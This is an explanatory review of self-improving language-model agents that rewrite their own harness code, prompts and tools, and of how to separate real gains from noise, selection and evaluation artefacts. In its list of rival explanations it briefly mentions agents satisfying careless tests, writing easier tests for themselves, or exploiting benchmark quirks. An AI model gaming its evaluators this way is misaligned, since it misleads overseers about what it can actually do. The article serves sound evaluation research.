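# When language-model agents edit their own code and policies: how to tell real improvement from evaluation artefacts

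## What does it mean for an agent to edit its own code or policy?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a software bug or configuring a server. The model itself only turns text into more text. Other software, which researchers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold, assembles the model's input, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, stores notes and ends the run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for everything around them: prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

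Training changes θ, but the agents discussed here keep θ fixed and change Σ. They can do this because a harness consists of ordinary text and code, which language models can write. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, on the same set of software bugs, GPT-4 had a success rate of 2.7% with an early harness built on document retrieval and 28.3% with CodeR.

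The idea of an agent that edits its own code predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that Ren and colleagues count among the forerunners of today's self-editing agents, changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. No such proof is available for a reworded prompt, so present-day agents try the change on some tasks and look at the score. This is less reliable than a proof because the score can be misleading.

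### A small example

An agent that repairs bugs might have instructions to find the faulty code, change it and report back. Logs of its failed runs might show that it often changed the right file, broke something nearby and stopped without running the project's tests. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, list quitting before testing among the main ways agents fail, and trace such failures more to the design of the harness than to the model family.

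The agent now adds a line to its own instructions telling it to run the tests before finishing and fix any failures. On the next bug, the model's weights are unchanged, but its input includes that line, so it runs the tests, finds the failure and fixes it. The rule could also be written as code, in a function that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop and returns any failures to the model. The function runs every time, unlike an instruction, which the model may overlook.

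*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints several edits that models made to their own harnesses. MiniMax M2.5 started with an instruction to inspect the workspace and identify the smallest relevant edit. It changed this to an instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible. On a task that required counting the tokens in a dataset, the agent with the old harness explored at length and left no answer file. With the new harness, it found the relevant part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back. Comparing the two logs shows how the edit changed the agent's behaviour, but cannot establish that the edit helps on average. Another edit switched on a limit of 50 tool messages, after which the harness sends the model a message that it appears to be stuck in a loop.

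### What can change, and who changes it

Prompts are the easiest thing to edit, followed by memory, where an agent may store a lesson from one task and retrieve it in another. Tools are the operations that the model can call, such as a file editor, and an agent can rewrite a clumsy one or add a new one. Control code determines how many turns a run may take, what happens after an error and which parts of a long history the model still receives. Research groups differ widely in how much of this they let the agent edit. Zhang and colleagues confine edits to declared slots in a single file, while *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) makes the agent's entire source code editable and keeps fixed only a small interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run.

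A model can also edit a program that acts without it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write a file, policy.py, that plays Atari video games such as Breakout. The program chooses the moves, and the model revises the program between rounds.

A policy here is the editable set of rules, or the editable program, that decides what the agent does. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning often use the word for the model itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses "policy updates" to mean changes to the model's weights.

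The proposer is the person or system that writes an edit. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that the agent makes to itself from changes that a separate "teacher" makes after studying the agent's records, with changes the two make together falling in between. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a capable coding model can patch its own harness, but a small or narrowly specialised agent needs an outside proposer.

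Self-editing is a matter of degree, even when the same model uses the harness and revises it. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), each model built and revised the harness through which it played a set of puzzle games. It did so with OpenCode, a general coding tool that never changed, so a better game harness did not give the model better tools for editing. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues run the proposer under the current harness, so an accepted edit can affect how later edits are made.

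An edit also has to last beyond the current task. Agents constantly adjust within a task by retrying failed commands, revising plans or keeping notes on what they have tried. Ren and colleagues treat these adjustments as temporary state, which the agent usually discards when the task ends, and reserve "self-improvement" for changes that persist into later tasks. An agent that runs the tests on its third try at a bug has only retried, but if it adds a rule to its instructions to run the tests, it starts every later bug with changed instructions. Live-SWE-agent is a borderline case because it writes new tools while it solves a task. Those tools are a lasting edit only if they are still in place when the next task begins.

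### The loop

Most self-editing systems follow roughly the same cycle.

1. The system runs the incumbent, meaning the currently accepted version of the agent, on a set of tasks.
2. It saves a trace of each run, a full log of messages, commands and results. An evaluator, which may be a set of unit tests, a simulator, a grading script or a model acting as judge, gives each run a score.
3. The proposer studies the traces and writes an edit. Applying the edit to the incumbent produces a candidate.
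4. The system runs the candidate on tasks and scores it in the same way.
5. An acceptance rule compares the two scores and either installs the candidate as the new incumbent or discards it.
6. The cycle starts again from whichever version survived.

Self-Harness illustrates these steps. After running the current version of the agent, the system sorts the failed runs by why the evaluator rejected them, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general weakness that behaviour exposes. Two runs that timed out can go into separate groups if one repeated a broken command and the other waited on a download, because they need different repairs. The proposer then writes several distinct edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one weakness.

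The system scores every candidate on two groups of tasks. The proposer sees traces from the first group and nothing from the second. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of tasks passed in each group. The system accepts a candidate only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

A candidate that gains three tasks in one group but loses one in the other fails this rule, even though its total rises by two, while one that gains a single task and loses none passes. The rule sets no minimum margin, so Zhang and colleagues repeat the evaluation and add up the results to make it less likely that a candidate passes by luck.

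Some loops have no separate step for accepting changes. Lehmann and Vahdati let each model decide whether to revise its harness or leave it alone, and the models chose to revise it all 54 times. They treat picking changes that help on unseen tasks as a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it can build a working harness, repair it when it crashes and turn a log into a concrete change.

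### What a score measures

What matters about a harness is how well the agent would do, on average, across the whole range of tasks that it is meant for. In the notation of Shah and Kathrotia, slightly simplified, the true quality of a harness h is

Q(h) = E[R(x, τ)],

where x is a task drawn at random from that range, τ is the trace that the fixed model produces on x under h, and R is 1 if the evaluator passes the run and 0 if it does not. The letter E denotes the average over all such tasks and all the ways in which a run might go.

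Nobody can observe Q. A measured score is an average over a limited number of tasks and attempts, so it depends partly on which tasks are sampled and on the randomness in each run. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) isolate the run-to-run randomness by holding the benchmark fixed. They write a measured score as the agent's expected score on that benchmark plus evaluation noise, an error that averages out to zero over many repetitions.

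The gap between an agent's measured score and its true quality can be large. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, so its true quality is 50%. In about one evaluation in four, it will pass 12 or more, scoring at least 60% without any edit. Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated one frozen harness ten times on the same 20 games, and the scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. When a measured score rises but true quality does not, the increase is an evaluation artefact.

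Which tasks produce a score matters as much as how many there are. The evolve set contains every task whose results help to propose or select edits. Developers often reserve part of it as a validation set, whose results the acceptance rule uses but the proposer does not. They use a held-out test set only to score the final version of the agent, after freezing it. In its code-implementation domain, *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses 128 tasks to generate edits, 54 others to choose among candidates and another 86 for the final test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits one benchmark's 89 tasks into 36 for development and 53 for testing, and balances the two groups by difficulty.

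The labels that papers give their task sets are not reliable. Self-Harness calls its second group of tasks "held-out", but uses their scores to decide which edits to keep. That makes the group a validation set, and a gain on it is weaker evidence than the same gain on tasks that had no influence on the edits.

Papers also differ in how they count attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, so pass@1 is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With five independent attempts per task, the first agent's pass@5 is still 50%, while the second's is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

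Comparing an old pass@1 with a new pass@5 would thus nearly double the second agent's score without any edit. An edit can also produce this increase inside the harness, by making the agent try five times and submit whichever attempt passes its checks. Which measure a paper uses depends on how it scores the attempts as well as how many it runs. Zhang and colleagues run each task twice and average the results, so their figure estimates pass@1. A task solved once counts as one half, whereas pass@2 would count it in full.

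### Two benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI had software developers screen for fairness. The agent receives the issue and the code, and its patch passes only if hidden tests show that it fixes the issue and preserves the project's existing behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and because every frontier model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

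Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated software environment, a reference solution and tests that check the outcome. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 were defective. Their repairs, released as version 2.1, raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. The benchmark has since reached version 4.0, which has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

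### Rival explanations for a higher score

Suppose that the bug-fixing agent solved 20 of 50 bugs before it added the rule about running tests, and 24 afterwards. The rule may well have made it better. The same numbers also fit several other accounts:

- Luck: the candidate had a good day, and a second evaluation would put it back at 20.
- Repeated selection: the system tried thirty edits on the same 50 bugs and kept the highest score, which would exceed 20 even if all thirty edits were worthless.
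- Evaluation shortcuts: the edit taught the agent something that the evaluator rewards and that solves no bugs, such as a way of satisfying a careless test.
- Self-written tests: the agent wrote the tests that produced the score, and the new ones are easier.
- Fitting to the evolve set: the edit suits these 50 bugs and does nothing for others.
- Extra computation: running tests and repairing failures takes more model calls, and the unedited agent might have solved 24 bugs with the same allowance.

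## Which agents have edited themselves, and what gains were reported?

### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, divides the Gödel machine into two parts. One acts in the world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its rewards and whatever its designer knows about the environment. The searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof, until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Utility here is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life,

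u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present moment, T is the end of the machine's life and r is the reward at each step. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, its search continues and may find something better. A rewrite that provably beats leaving the code alone therefore also beats waiting for the alternatives, so Schmidhuber can call each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms. But the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a real machine would run out of time or memory before proving many others. With language models, even a plausible edit can make the agent worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel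 Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, rely on measured scores instead of proofs. They start with a short program that they call an improver. Given a piece of code and a function that scores it, the improver asks a model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take its own source as the thing to improve:

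Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here L is the model, Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks.

Zelikman and colleagues tried this on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees ten-bit strings, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must label new strings correctly. The researchers repeated the whole process five times and scored the improvers on 50 puzzle instances not used during improvement. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three models started from the same improver, so testing candidates and keeping the best does not ensure progress when the model's proposals are poor.

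GPT-4 rewrote the improver into a more elaborate search program, using methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, also beat the original on five other problems without further changes. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem. A cap on calls to the model limited how much an improver could gain by using more computation.

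The agent in *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can change its own code while it runs. It can read its program from memory, test its current way of solving tasks, begin another round of improvement, or replace any part of the program, including the procedure that decides what to edit. With GPT-3.5, the resulting agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Plain chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, scored 28.0%, and Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs new agents, scored 53.4%.

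The lead over Meta Agent Search was much smaller on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU (70.9% against 69.6%) and GPQA (34.9% against 34.6%). Yin and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about three points either way, so neither lead is distinguishable from zero. The intervals come from resampling the test results, so they show how precisely the test measured a finished agent, but not how good an agent a second self-improvement run would have produced.

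### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to software engineering agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with one deliberately simple agent, which had a command line and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. They ran 80 rounds of editing and kept the working agents in an archive, so any of them could become the starting point for a later edit.

To choose which agent to edit, the system gives each one in the archive a weight

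w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of its direct offspring that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of an equally untried agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four working offspring, its weight drops to 0.1. Strong agents thus get most of the attention, but the system keeps returning to neglected ones.

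A separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what the chosen agent should change in its own code. o1 reads the agent's source code, the log of a task the agent failed, the patch the agent submitted and the benchmark's test results. Under its prompt, o1 must propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, and the proposal must not be specific to a single repository or issue. o1 writes this up as a feature request, which the agent implements in a copy of its own code.

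The diagnosis prompt for SWE-bench also contains the private tests that decide whether a patch passes. The agent never sees these tests while solving tasks, but o1 could in principle leak an answer through its feature request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of hard-coded solutions.

Testing every new agent on a whole benchmark would cost too much, so the system tests in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each agent first attempts 10 tasks, and those that can no longer edit code are dropped. The rest attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a collection of programming exercises in six languages, an agent that solves over 40% of its first 10 tasks moves on to a set of 50.

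An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent. Self-Harness, by contrast, discards any candidate that does worse on either group of tasks. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have ended that lineage. Scores still influence which agents become parents and determine which agent counts as the best at the end. The agents cannot edit the rules for the archive or for choosing parents.

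The edits are ordinary engineering. One adds a function that inspects the agent's patch when it finishes. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the harness resets the repository and tries again, up to a total of three attempts. Other edits let the agent view a range of lines and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Later edits make the agent produce several solutions and use another model call to choose among them.

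### How much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is real?

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Luck cannot explain a rise this large, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% would practically never solve 100 of 200 tasks, even with 80 chances. But the result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The same tasks also guided the search, so they are not a held-out test set. All 200 come from three Python projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy, and most are from Django.

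The Darwin Gödel Machine also started from a low score. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Darwin Gödel Machine spent its 80 rounds catching up with what engineers had already achieved. This is a substantial result for an automatic process, but it does not show that self-editing could add thirty points to an agent that was already good.

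The Polyglot results show more clearly how much the search tasks inflated the gain. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the best agent again solved 19 of the original 50, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%, while the starting agent solved about 14% of them. By this estimate, the agent improved by about 14 points on mostly fresh tasks, compared with 24 on the tasks that guided the search.

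Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the whole Polyglot experiment three times. The average final score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is evidence that the method regularly finds a better agent, although three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much the results vary.

They then switched off parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
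|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the system, the starting agent wrote every edit, so the agents being tested could improve but the editor could not. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so most of the full system's 30-point gain did not require an agent to get better at editing itself. The remaining 11 points are the apparent benefit of self-modification. On Polyglot the gap between the two versions is ten points, several times the spread among the three full runs, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not report how much the weaker versions vary from run to run.

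The version that kept only the latest working agent gained almost nothing, even though it also tested a series of candidates on the same benchmark. Repeated testing alone is therefore unlikely to have lifted the full system to 50%. But this version was at a disadvantage, because every bad edit became the basis for the next one. Only 32.5% of the agents it generated could still edit code, against 51.3% in the full system.

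None of these comparisons rules out extra computation as the cause of the gains. The versions without self-modification or the archive cost about $10,000 each per run, and the full system cost more than twice that. Its better agents also cost more to use than the starting agent, and some of their edits only add more attempts at each task. A matched-budget baseline would give the starting agent the same computation and let it, for example, make several attempts and choose one. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the thirty points the starting agent could have gained from extra computation alone.

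Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the edits suited only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, by running the starting and evolved agents with other models. On SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. These large gains are evidence against the edits having exploited some quirk of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the tasks were still the same 200, so the test provides little evidence about whether the agent had adapted to those particular bugs.

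The same test gave a much weaker result on Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to solve the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the edits. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also solved the tasks, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the evolved agent 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but each difference is about three tasks out of 225, which chance could easily produce. Most of the benefit seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

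Testing an agent on a different benchmark checks whether its edits merely fit the original tasks or exploit their grader. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. In another run that used only Python exercises, the best agent still far outperformed the starting agent on the other languages. These results are the best evidence that the agents acquired something general. But an agent that makes more attempts would probably do better on any benchmark, so extra computation could still explain the gains.

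### When the best agent always makes the next edit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler system, SICA. It also keeps an archive, but the highest-scoring agent so far always writes the next version. That agent reads the archive, decides what to improve and makes the change, so it has more control over its own development than an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

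SICA's starting agent was more elaborate, with separate sub-agents for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. Another model checked on the work every 30 seconds and could stop an agent that was stuck. SICA could edit all of this. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini.

Robeyns and colleagues define the best agent by a mixture of accuracy, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds).

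Utility counts cost only up to $10 and time only up to 300 seconds, and running out of time halves an agent's utility. A solved task that cost $2 and took two minutes scores 0.85, while a failed one with the same cost and time scores 0.35. An agent can therefore raise its utility by working faster or more cheaply, without solving more tasks.

The main reported gain is a rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified, measured on a fixed random subset of 50 tasks. Scores on those tasks also helped to decide which agent made the next edit, and there was no separate test set. The percentages do not quite fit the size of the subset, because 50 tasks marked once each as pass or fail can only give multiples of 2%, so 17% and 53% must come from a slightly different count.

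Robeyns and colleagues report the score of every version in their run, which cost about $7,000. From the starting agent to the fifteenth revision, the percentages were 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51. The scores clearly trend upward, and the last two are far above the first three. But 53% is the highest of sixteen measurements, and the version just before it scored 27%. Because each version was tested only once, it is unclear whether a bad edit caused that drop and a good one the recovery, or whether the scores are unstable.

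Robeyns and colleagues also cancelled any task that ran longer than five minutes, which they think lowered the starting score below what the model could normally achieve. They attribute much of the early gain to faster file editing, since the starting agent could only overwrite whole files. The later agents performed better under this limit, but with more time the starting agent might have solved some of the same tasks, so the 36-point gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

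Higher spending is less likely to explain the gains here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Across all the benchmarks in the run, the average cost per task fell from $1.91 to $1.70 between the first version and the last, and the average time fell from 130 to 115 seconds. However, the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, rose by a quarter, from 240,000 to 300,000.

Scores on the other benchmarks rose less. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, went from 65% to 71% after dipping to 54% along the way. On a task that required finding where a piece of code was defined, accuracy rose from 35% to 40%, helped by a search tool the agent wrote in the ninth round. Robeyns and colleagues remark that this tool may have taken advantage of the benchmark code being mostly Python.

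In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues applied SICA to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and saw little improvement. o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets, while the starting agent built around it averaged 76%. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. They suspect that some of SICA's later additions, which were meant to make the model reason in a set way, interrupted reasoning that it already did well.

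The SICA paper has no ablations like those for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The closest thing to an outside check is a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always edits its best agent, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built to imitate SICA's approach. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 39.7%. This supports the claim that repeatedly editing the best agent can produce a large gain, though the harness and tasks were different from SICA's.

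### Learning from more than one failure

Both systems kept records of many attempts, but each edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine began with a single failed task. One failure may reveal a weakness in the agent or just an unlucky choice on that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent compare several attempts before it edits its code. Sometimes the agent compares its own work on two tasks to look for a recurring fault. At other times it sees how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task the first agent had failed, and tries to adopt what worked. The rest of the design follows the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents to edit by how well their descendants perform.

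Liu and colleagues compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 24 edits and 200 evaluations, where an evaluation is one agent's attempt at one task. On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised it from 68.3% to 78.3% and 73.3%, respectively. Both benchmarks used the 60-task subsets from earlier work, so the five-point difference on SWE-bench is three tasks. An appendix gives 61.7% for the result that the tables list as 78.3%, which would put the evolved agent below its starting point.

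The equal budgets make it unlikely that the Mendel Gödel Machine won by searching longer. Chance is harder to rule out, because Liu and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each search and acknowledge that they could run few restarts. In their ablation on Polyglot, they switched off comparisons between agents and kept comparisons among each agent's own attempts. This version scored 74.6%, below the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Comparing an agent's own attempts may do harm unless agents are also compared with each other, but it is at least as likely that scores at this scale can shift by a few tasks from one search to the next.

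The tests on other tasks are more convincing. Liu and colleagues froze the best Polyglot agent and ran it on the full benchmark, where it solved 210 of 225 tasks, or 93.3%. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, its score did not drop when it was tested beyond the tasks used in the search. They also ran it on 60 tasks from each of two other software benchmarks. It scored 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 16.7% and 41.7% for the starting agent.

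The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gains did not transfer in this way. After gaining 27 points on Polyglot, its agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, slightly above. This is the pattern one would expect if its edits mainly suited Polyglot. Even the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent gained only 10 to 13 points on other benchmarks, compared with 42 on Polyglot. Many of its edits add instructions to read the existing tests and interfaces closely before writing code and to match them exactly. These instructions are sound for any programming work, but they probably help most on Polyglot, where a typical task is to write one file to a given specification.

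How much self-editing helped depended on the model. Liu and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model built for coding but weaker at general reasoning. The score rose only from 33.3% to 41.7%, and they suggest that the model could write code well enough but was worse at working out why an agent had failed. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues had found a starker difference between models, as GPT-4 improved its own improver while weaker models made theirs worse.

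*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) writes its tools during a task and needs no earlier rounds of search, so there is no evolve set for its edits to overfit. Liu and colleagues say the agent starts with very little and can also revise its procedure to suit the bug it is fixing. Writing a tool takes extra model calls, so the added computation is the main alternative explanation for any advantage over an agent that cannot write tools.

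The table below covers the systems that make lasting edits and work on programming tasks.

| System | What is edited | Who proposes | Evaluator | Reported gain | Independent runs | Separate test tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues | The improver program | The current improver, using GPT-4 | Scoring functions for algorithmic problems | 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, the largest of five transfer gains | Five for the parity puzzle; one selected improver for transfer | Yes |
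| SICA, Robeyns and colleagues | The agent's whole codebase | The best agent so far | Benchmark accuracy, cost and time | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks | One shown | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, Zhang, Hu and colleagues | The agent's codebase | o1 suggests the change; the parent agent writes it | SWE-bench tests | 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of up to 200 tasks | One shown | Not for the headline; Polyglot served as a transfer test |
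| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, Zhang, Hu and colleagues | The agent's codebase | o1 suggests the change; the parent agent writes it | Polyglot tests | 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark | Three for the search; one agent tested in full | Partly: the full benchmark includes the search tasks |
| Mendel Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues | The agent's codebase | The agent being edited, from compared attempts | SWE-bench tests | 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 tasks | Not reported | No |
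| Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot, Liu and colleagues | The agent's codebase | The agent being edited, from compared attempts | Polyglot tests | 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60-task subset | Not reported | Not for the headline; two other benchmarks served as transfer tests |

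## Is the reported gain larger than chance variation?

The bug-fixing agent from the earlier example fixed 20 of 50 bugs before it added a rule to its instructions and 24 afterwards. Whether the four extra fixes show a real improvement depends on how much the score varies between runs of an unchanged agent.

### Testing the same agent twice

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of one unchanged harness on the same 51 tasks. The harness passed 30, 30 and 31 tasks, but 20 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. On average, about 26% of the tasks changed result between two runs. The totals stayed nearly the same because about as many tasks changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

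If the 50 bugs behave in the same way, the difference between two tests of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.26), or 3.6 bugs. The agent would solve at least four more bugs on the second test about one time in six. So the rise from 20 to 24 is weak evidence that the new rule helped.

The same calculation applies to SICA, whose score on 50 tasks rose from 27% to 53% between two consecutive versions. If results on SICA's tasks change between repeated tests as often as results on the robot tasks did, the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 26-point rise is more than three times that, so the edit between those versions probably raised the score, although SICA's tasks may have been noisier than the robot tasks.

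Scores on larger benchmarks are steadier, but they still vary between runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A single agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always pick its most likely next token.

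A large gain can hold up on retesting but be smaller than first measured. The harness that Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated ten times had scored 20.38 in its initial version and 53.56 after two revisions. The ten scores, which include the 53.56, averaged 48.53. Even the lowest, 43.38, was far above 20.38, so the revisions almost certainly helped, but the 53.56 was about five points too high.

### Two sources of variation

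An improvement method is also partly random. If it runs twice from the same starting agent, the model will propose different edits, the loop will keep different ones, and the two runs will end with different agents. Zeng and colleagues separate this from the noise in testing. Let A be the agent that one run produces, Y(A) its expected score over many tests, and Ŷ the score from a single test. Then

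Var(Ŷ) = E[Var(Ŷ | A)] + Var(Y(A)) = σ² + τ².

The first term, σ², is the variance of the evaluation noise, averaged over the agents that the method might produce. The second, τ², is the run-to-run variance, which measures how much those agents differ in true quality. Their square roots, σ and τ, are in percentage points.

When comparing two finished agents, only σ² matters, the variance between repeated tests of the same agent. Testing each agent M times cuts the variance of its average score to σ²/M. Comparing two methods also involves τ², the variance between agents produced by the same method. Only running the whole method again reduces the uncertainty from τ², however many times each agent is tested.

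Results can vary much more between runs of a method than between repeated evaluations of the same agent. Zeng and colleagues ran Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites harness code, eight times with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. The finished agents averaged 22.6%, against 18.8% for the initial harness. Evaluation noise was 2.2 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.3 points. Running the method once and testing the resulting agent carefully would therefore show how good that agent was, but very little about the method. Even the average over eight runs has a standard error of more than four points, so the 3.8-point gain could be due to chance.

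To estimate σ², Zeng and colleagues test each finished agent M times, calculate the variance of its scores and average this variance over agents. To estimate τ², they take the variance of the agents' mean scores and subtract σ²/M, the noise that remains in each mean. Both estimates use a fixed set of test tasks, so they leave out the chance variation in which tasks a benchmark contains.

### How many runs a comparison needs

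Suppose a researcher runs each of two methods N times and tests every finished agent once. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2(τ² + σ²)/N). To detect a true difference Δ reliably, N must be large enough to make this small compared with Δ. The formula is

N ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)/Δ)²(τ² + σ²).

Here z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the methods are equally good, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ.

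On Terminal-Bench, the typical standard deviation of a method's score when it is run once and tested once, √(τ² + σ²), is 4.1 points. For a true lead of 3.4 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs per method. One improvement run on this benchmark uses about 43 million tokens, so the 46 runs for two methods would use about two billion before any final testing.

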